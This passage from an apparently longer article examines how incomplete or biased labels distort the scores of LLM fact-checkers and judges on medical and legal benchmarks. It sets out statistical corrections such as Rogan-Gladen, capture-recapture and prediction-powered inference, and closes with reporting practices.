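The 203 sections also give a better idea of GPT-5's recall than the adjudicated 71%, which GPT-5's own flags inflate. The 402 disputed sections went to adjudicators because a person had flagged them, and GPT-5 flagged half of them. This suggests that GPT-5's recall is well below 71%, though it isn't an exact measure because not all of the 402 contain errors.

The run that helped to build the labels also scores higher against them than fresh runs do. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times, median recall against the doctors' labels fell from 71% to 67%, and precision also fell, as mentioned in the first section.

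Search-engine contests have long penalized new engines for finding good documents that no earlier engine had found, because the judges read only the documents that the competing engines returned. In MDHJudgments, Gemini 3.5 Flash's recall was eight points below that of the fresh GPT-5 runs, but part of that gap may similarly arise because GPT-5 tends to repeat its own earlier flags.

### How far do missing labels explain the MedExpert results?

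The GPT-5.4 fact-checker in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* had a recall of 17% and a precision of 5.6% on the full MedExpert dataset. These percentages imply that it refuted a claim in about 680 sentences, and that clinicians had marked errors in only 38 of them.

In the MedExpert re-audit by Cecil and Freedman, doctors agreed with the GPT-5 judge on 51 (78%) of the 65 sections that only it had flagged. If 78% of the fact-checker's 642 unmatched flags were also right, its precision would be 79%.

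That correction is probably too large, because the re-audit defined error more broadly than MedExpert's clinicians did. According to DeLucia and colleagues, the clinicians recorded omissions separately, on a scale from mild to life-threatening. They were not looking for harmless mistakes. One upheld flag concerned how an answer classified a cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy. Another concerned the claim that a non-stress test monitors the mother's health, when it monitors the baby's.

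The published categories show roughly how much the definition matters. Of the 51 upheld sections, about 11 had a comment about missing information and 4 had one about citations. Without those, at least 36 of the 65 remain (55%). If the roughly 16 sections with a comment about clarity are also excluded, at least 20 remain (31%). This is a strict test, because an unclear section can also contain a false statement. If only 31% of the fact-checker's unmatched flags were right, its precision would be about 35%, still six times the published figure.

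Applying any of these rates to the fact-checker is also risky. The GPT-5 judge read whole sections and used its own knowledge, while the fact-checker, GPT-5.4, checked isolated claims against retrieved passages, so the fact-checker's flags could be wrong much more often.

GPT-5.4's precision could be low because errors are rare, even if no labels are missing. Clinicians later cleared 139 of the marked sentences, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 17 of those (12%). If it flagged 12% of all correct sentences and found 26% of the errors, as it did in the double-checked subset, and only 2.2% of sentences contained errors, its precision against complete labels would be between 4% and 5%.

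That false-alarm rate probably overestimates the rate on ordinary text, because a clinician had already criticized each of the 139 sentences in some way. So the published precision can't show whether the checker raises hundreds of false alarms or finds hundreds of overlooked errors.

Missing labels can't explain the software's low recall, because recall counts only the errors that clinicians marked. But a false label lowers recall when a checker rightly leaves the correct sentence unflagged and is scored as missing an error. Removing the 139 cleared sentences raised GPT-5.4's recall from 17% to 26%, though the model still missed 64 of the 86 errors that clinicians had confirmed.

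The software's recall on all errors, including those the clinicians overlooked, could be higher than 26% if many of the 642 flags are right, because the software would then be good at finding a kind of error that clinicians tended not to mark. Recall could also be lower, since the software and the clinicians may both have missed many of the same errors.

Correcting labels in only one direction can make a score less accurate. The clinicians who helped the Johns Hopkins researchers reviewed only sentences already marked as errors, so they could remove error marks but not add them to other sentences. They cleared 17 of the roughly 38 marked sentences that GPT-5.4 had flagged. If the full dataset adopted only those corrections, GPT-5.4's precision would fall from 5.6% to about 3%. The score would then be less accurate, even though each changed label would be more accurate, if many of GPT-5.4's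 flags on unmarked sentences are correct.

### Re-examining a verifier's disagreements

The better a verifier becomes, the more its score depends on mistakes in the labels. If 10% of a benchmark's true-or-false labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%. Huang and colleagues argue in *DeepFact* that verifiers are now good enough for this to matter on some established benchmarks. They ran their search agent, DeepFact-Eval, on three of these benchmarks and had people re-examine cases where it disagreed with the labels.

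SciFact contains scientific claims paired with abstracts that support or refute them. DeepFact-Eval matched SciFact's label on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6%. Huang and colleagues first checked whether the supplied abstract justified the label. Where it did, experts compared the benchmark's reasoning with DeepFact-Eval's, without knowing which was which.

| Outcome of the 29 disputes | Claims | Counted for DeepFact-Eval |
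|---|---|---|
| The abstract did not justify the label | 12 | 12 |
| Experts preferred DeepFact-Eval's reasoning | 4 | 4 |
| Experts preferred the benchmark's reasoning | 6 | 0 |
| Experts could not decide | 7 | 3 |

Adding 19 claims to the original 159 gives 178, or 94.7%. Most of the improvement comes from the 12 cases in the first row. The last row is an extrapolation. In the blind comparison, experts sided with DeepFact-Eval in four of the ten cases they could decide and with the benchmark in six, and the researchers assumed the same rate for the remaining seven cases.

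In those 12 cases, the label lacked support, but the opposite verdict was not necessarily right. One claim, labelled true, was that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but carriers of one rare variant had about twice the odds of the disease, with a wide margin of error. DeepFact-Eval rated the claim false, which was probably right because the claim covers all variants of the gene.

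A second dispute is about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the study abstract supplied with the claim supports it. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The label could be correct if the benchmark measures whether the abstract supports the claim, while DeepFact-Eval could be correct if it measures whether the claim is true. If DeepFact-Eval received credit only for the four cases that experts decided in its favour, its score would be 86.7%.

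Factcheck-Bench contains claims from chatbot answers to general questions. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels on 36 of 200 claims, for a score of 82.0%. The score rose to 93.0% after the researchers themselves re-examined the disputes. That rise equals 22 claims, but the paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disputes to likely annotation noise. Counting all 32 in DeepFact-Eval's favor would give a score of 98%. Some of the disputed claims have no clear answer, such as whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable". Dropping such claims would be fairer than crediting either side.

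Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, a dataset by Malaviya and colleagues that includes medical answers. They took 100 sentences that the original experts had labeled definitely correct and 100 they had labeled definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no checkable claim. New experts re-annotated 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

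This suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong. But the new experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have found the same sources as DeepFact-Eval and made some of the same mistakes.

### Errors hidden by agreement

All three re-audits covered only cases where the agent and the label disagreed, so they could raise the agent's score but not lower it. The benchmark had already marked the agent wrong in these cases, and a review could only confirm that or change the mark to correct. Nobody reviewed the cases where the agent and the label agreed, so any mistake they shared still counted as a correct answer.

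Nobody re-examined the 159 SciFact claims on which DeepFact-Eval matched the label. If 5% of those shared verdicts were wrong, the corrected score would be about 90% instead of 94.7%. If 12% were wrong, it would return to its uncorrected value of 84.6%.

A figure of 12% is plausible. In *DeepFact*'s first audit round, a fifth of the apparent agreements between expert and agent on known-answer items were mistakes. Those items were deliberately difficult and the agent was weaker, so the share on SciFact may be much lower. Huang and colleagues do not estimate it.

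The *NewsBench* review was narrower still, because it covered only claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. It found that 60% of these "false" verdicts were right or ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues therefore conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. The two figures imply that about 62% had matched the experts' labels before the review. The review left out false claims that the judge had passed, so it doesn't measure the judge's recall. The 85% figure also counts ambiguous claims in the judge's favor, although the experts' "true" verdicts on those claims may be just as defensible.

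Legal benchmarks are open to the same bias. Princeton researchers, for example, corrected the labels in their LePhantomCite benchmark using only the GPT-5 agent's flags. None of the legal studies discussed here re-examines a sample of verdicts on which the software and the labels agree.

Reviewing disagreements is still a sensible way to improve labels, because reviewers usually find more mistakes per hour in disputed claims than in agreed ones. The bias arises when researchers use the corrected labels to score the same system that prompted the corrections. Repeated corrections can also fit a benchmark to one system's tendencies. Huang and colleagues recognise this danger in their own benchmark and plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

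Even a small check of SciFact's 159 agreed claims would help. If experts re-examined a random 50 and found no mistakes, a shared error rate above about 6% would be unlikely. DeepFact-Eval's corrected score would then probably be at least 89%, provided the 19 credited disputes were sound.

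## How can a benchmark correct for its graders' errors?

Organisers can estimate a chatbot's true error rate without finding every error. They need evidence of what their graders miss, which can come from tests of the graders, the overlap between two graders' findings, or expert verdicts on a random sample. These corrections change the overall rate but not the individual labels, so organisers can estimate that a benchmark has missed about 150 errors without knowing which claims contain them.

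### Working back from the measured rate

The simplest correction reverses the formula in the previous section:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the annotator with 21% recall and 99% specificity, who reported errors in 5% of claims, the top of the fraction is 0.05 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.04 and the bottom is 0.21 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.20. The corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%, which was the true rate in that example. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) presented this correction for disease screening, because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill.

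Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the standard error by 5. With 1,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4% for the measured rate and from 13% to 27% for the corrected rate.

Even that interval assumes that the organisers know the annotator's recall and specificity exactly. If specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 16%, and at 96% it would be 6%. If the organisers measured recall with planted errors that were easier to find than natural ones, they might get 40% instead of 21%, and the formula would then give 10%, half the true rate.

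The formula cannot be used if the grader is no better than chance, because the denominator is then zero. If the measured rate is lower than the grader's false-flag rate, the result is negative. That would happen if organisers used RefChecker's false-flag rate on legal claims, about 8%, to correct the 1.5% hallucination rate that Das and colleagues later reported for claims in GPT-5's GDPR answers.

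*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4, which labelled pairs of points from different peer reviews as similar or not. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and mislabelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The study used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's labels on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates were the same for that larger set. Because the calibration set produced only three false positives, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty has little effect on the corrected estimate if half of the pairs are similar, but a large effect if only one in twenty is.

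### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for errors. Suppose a reader finds 42 real errors, a tool finds 160, and 34 are on both lists. The tool found 34 of the reader's 42, or 81%. If it also found 81% of all the errors, there are about 198:

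estimated total = 42 × 160 / 34 ≈ 198

The two lists contain 168 different errors, so about 30 are on neither list. Accounting only for chance, the 95% interval for the estimated total is roughly 170 to 220 errors.

An adjudicator has to confirm the flags first. If 18 false alarms stayed on the tool's list, the estimate would rise to 220. The method also assumes that the reader and the tool find errors independently. If both find the same easy errors, the estimate is too low, and nobody can tell from the lists alone. For example, if the tool had found all 42 of the reader's errors, the formula would give 160, implying that no errors were missed, even if both had missed 40.

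MDHJudgments allows a rough estimate of how many sections contain errors. GPT-5 flagged 203 of the 402 sections on which annotators disagreed, and doctors upheld 530 of all its flags. If all 402 sections were faulty and GPT-5 found the same share of faulty sections elsewhere, there would be about 1,050 in total. But some of the 402 were sound. If 13% were, in line with the doctors' verdicts on annotators' flags, and GPT-5 passed all of those, the estimate falls to about 910. Cecil and Freedman report 692 faulty sections based on the doctors' verdicts, so at least 200 more may remain. The estimate is too rough to publish as a score, since the doctors may have upheld too many flags, but it is a good reason to check the sections that nobody flagged.

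Screening programmes have a similar problem, because usually only people who test positive get a confirmatory test. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, Walter considers what researchers can learn in that situation when everyone takes two initial tests.

### Adjudicating a random sample

Experts can instead check a random sample of claims and use it to correct a tool's verdicts on all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method for scientific data such as protein structures. For an error rate, the formula is:

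corrected rate = tool's rate on all claims + (experts' rate on the sample − tool's rate on the sample)

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 claims and flags 17.8% of them as errors. Expert adjudicators check a random 500 without knowing which ones the tool flagged. Comparing their verdicts with the tool's shows that it missed errors in 20 claims (4%) and wrongly flagged 9 (1.8%). The tool therefore flagged 2.2 percentage points too few, and adding this to 17.8% gives a corrected error rate of 20%.

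The standard error comes from two sources:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the tool's verdicts / 10,000)

Here a difference is the expert's verdict minus the tool's, counting an error as 1 and a correct claim as 0. The difference is zero for 471 of the 500 claims, so it varies much less than the experts' verdicts do. The standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 if the organisers use only the 500 expert verdicts. Without the tool, experts would have to check more than 1,200 claims to get the same precision.

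An adjudicator working at the pace of the three pharmacists in the earlier study would take about nine hours to check 500 claims. At $130 an hour, each adjudicator would cost about $1,200.

This method assumes nothing about the tool's accuracy, but it treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If first-pass annotators with 21% recall labelled the sample, they would report errors in about 5% of it. The correction would lower the tool's figure of 17.8% to 5%, with a confidence interval that excludes the true rate of 20%. The sample therefore needs better checking than the rest of the benchmark. For example, two people and a tool could check each claim independently before an adjudicator decides.

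The tool's developers must also avoid adjusting its prompt after looking at its mistakes on the labelled items, even informally, as Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The tool would then do better on those items than on others, and the correction would be too small. If the tool and the experts agree on every sampled item, the formula treats the tool as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items, one miss and one false flag, and disclosing them.

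### When is the tool worth using?

A poor tool can make the estimate less precise than the expert verdicts alone. A later version of the method, called PPI++, reduces this risk by giving the tool less weight when its verdicts track the experts' poorly. Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert verdicts the combination is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of items experts checked, N is the total, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the tool's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.66, so combining 500 expert verdicts with the tool's gives an estimate about as precise as 1,340 expert verdicts alone would. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a tool below 0.2.

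The medical tools described earlier fall on both sides of those limits. The GPT-5 judge in MDHJudgments has a ρ² of about 0.5, calculated from its published recall and precision, though the labels are biased in its favour. The GPT-5.4 fact-checker has a ρ² of about 0.004 on the full MedExpert dataset. If experts checked 500 of the dataset's 10,000 sentences, adding the fact-checker's verdicts would improve precision only about as much as having experts check two more sentences. Adding those verdicts at full weight, as the original method does, would nearly double the standard error. MedExpert's incomplete labels may make the fact-checker look worse than it is, but they would have to be very incomplete to change the conclusion.

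Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system, but 30 is too few when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 claims will contain no errors about one time in five.

### Comparing the corrections

The next table gives the standard error of each correction when the true error rate is 20%, a grader checks 10,000 claims, and experts adjudicate a random 500 of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses those 500 to estimate the grader's recall and specificity. The figures come from the standard formulas.

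| Grader | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | The 500 expert verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with 21% recall and 99% specificity | 4.7 points | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Tool with 80% recall and 90% precision | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

With the weak reader, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a much worse estimate than ignoring the reader. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate when the correction is better than a human-only estimate. If a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, when half of the answers are wrong. By their formula, the requirement rises to about 96% when 5% of the answers are wrong.

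One test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the votes were used to measure its mistakes. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six chatbots. But the 95% intervals for their win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell similar chatbots apart. None of the seven judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on this benchmark to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task is easier.

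Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because organisers can use labels from another set of claims whose error rate differs. Suppose the tool with 80% recall is tested on a set in which half the claims are errors, as in *MedFact*. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 20% for the original claims, but the prediction-powered correction gives 27% because the tool misses more errors per 100 claims in the balanced set.

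This advantage depends on the judge having the same recall and specificity on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they differ. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
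|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral's raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and correcting them with shared labels made the error much larger. Mistral's recall and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, where guessing would give 1.00. This is a real case of a grader judging one model's answers less accurately than another's, though the grader was an LLM and the subject was exam questions.

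PPI++ ranked the right model first but exaggerated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, its estimate was too high by a similar amount. Fiedler takes the result as a warning against trusting any correction when a judge is this poor. The error may instead have arisen because the labelled questions were unrepresentative by chance, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is weak.

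For a medical or legal benchmark, it therefore seems safest to draw a random sample of each model's own answers and use a weighted prediction-powered correction. Organisers who can't afford new labels can fall back on borrowed ones, but they need evidence that the grader performs equally well on each model.

Judge scores still need correction even when they agree closely with experts' scores. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on uncorrected judge scores were most likely to find a false difference between systems when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false differences about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias can show up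 as a difference between systems.

### Corrections for medical judges

In ClinConsensus, for example, GPT-5.1 marked criteria as met 14 percentage points less often than the larger group of physicians did, so a correction would add 14 points to the scores it gives.

A new evaluation wouldn't have physicians' verdicts on every criterion. If physicians judged a random 1,000 of 82,500 criteria, combining their verdicts with GPT-5.1's would give an estimate about as precise as 1,500 physician verdicts alone (ρ² is about 0.35). This gain is useful but modest for a judge that agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

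Some researchers use "calibration" to mean training a judge to imitate experts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) introduces PrecepTron, an LLM judge fine-tuned on physicians' scores. Training on as few as 93 scored answers from two cases improved its performance. On real emergency-department cases, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Training can reduce a judge's bias, but it doesn't measure the bias that remains, so organisers would still need a random sample of expert verdicts from each new evaluation.

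### Claims from the same answer

The standard errors so far are valid only if each claim is an independent piece of evidence. But a chatbot that mistakes a newborn for an older child may give three wrong pieces of advice for the same reason, and a lawyer who misreads a statute while grading may misjudge every claim that depends on it. Ten errors in one answer are therefore weaker evidence about the chatbot's overall reliability than ten errors spread across ten answers.

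The loss depends on the number of claims per answer and on how strongly their verdicts are correlated:

variance multiplier = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation

Suppose the 10,000 claims come from 500 answers with 20 claims each, and the correlation within an answer is 0.1. If adjudicators check 25 whole answers, they still judge 500 claims, but the variance is 2.9 times as large, so the standard error of the prediction-powered estimate rises from 1.1 to 1.9 points. Checking one random claim from each of the 500 answers would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the adjudicators would have to read far more text for context.

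A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole answers. A computer draws 500 answers at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each answer's claims and verdicts together and recalculates the corrected rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. When two models answer the same questions, the computer should draw questions and keep both models' answers to each, because a hard question tends to make both models do worse.

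*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with 82 papers and 10,000 repetitions. But it resamples the 164 calibration pairs as if they were independent, so its intervals could be too narrow if many of the pairs come from the same few papers.

### Checking text that nobody flagged

Many benchmarks already pay experts to review every flag. The experts can also check a random sample of unflagged claims, which directly measures what the first search missed. In the example, the tool leaves 8,220 claims unflagged. If experts check 300 of these and find 15 errors (5%), about 410 errors remain among the unflagged claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 250 to 660. At the pharmacists' pace, checking the 300 claims takes less than six hours.

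If the experts find no errors in the 300, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 80 errors.

Organisers should mix the unflagged claims with the flagged ones and not tell adjudicators where each claim came from. If experts report errors in almost everything they see, as the adjudicating doctors did in MDHJudgments, a high error rate among the unflagged claims may reflect the experts' suspicion more than actual errors.

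Organisers can review flagged and unflagged claims at different rates if they weight the results accordingly. If they review every flag but only one unflagged claim in 27, each error in the unflagged sample counts 27 times. The results become unreliable if they choose claims based on earlier verdicts but use a formula meant for a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, although newer versions allow the plan to change as verdicts arrive.

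Known-answer items can show whether the adjudicators themselves are reliable, but organisers need enough true and false items. *DeepFact* had 120 false items and 23 true ones. Even an expert who correctly accepted all 23 true items might wrongly flag more than one in ten true claims in general. That leaves the expert's rate of wrongly flagging true claims far too uncertain for the Rogan-Gladen formula when errors are rare. Readers also need to know who wrote the items, what kinds of error they contain and whether the annotators expected them.

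### What to publish

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists for LLM judges. They ask researchers to state which correction they used, how they chose the human-labelled items, how many there were, and how uncertain the result is. Arawjo also asks for the judge's exact version and prompt. Fiedler also asks for the judge's recall and specificity for each model it grades, which would have warned readers about the wrong ranking in the biology test.

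Medical and legal benchmarks should also publish each grader's verdicts and reasons, including verdicts the grader later changed. Readers can't tell from a final label whether two doctors agreed from the start or one persuaded the other. Cecil and Freedman point out that Hegselmann and colleagues collected several judgments for a medical dataset but released only the consensus, so nobody else can rescore the dataset under a different rule. Hisada and colleagues set a better example with their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, releasing the intermediate wording and source of each criterion, along with the physicians' reasons for changing it. When a guideline changes, researchers can look up which criteria relied on the old version.

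Labels need version numbers, as in *DeepFact*, and each score should be reported with the label version it uses. A change log should also record which system's disagreement prompted each correction, and how many error labels reviewers added and removed. Readers could then see whether a system had gained from corrections it prompted, or whether reviewers had only removed error labels.

When qualified adjudicators disagree, organisers can publish a separate score for each group, as Cecil and Freedman do for GPT-5's recall. They should also report error rates separately for each group. In ClinConsensus, correcting GPT-5.1 towards the smaller group of physicians instead of the larger one would raise the score by about three points. Collecting more verdicts from either group would narrow the interval around that group's figure but would not remove the difference between the two groups.
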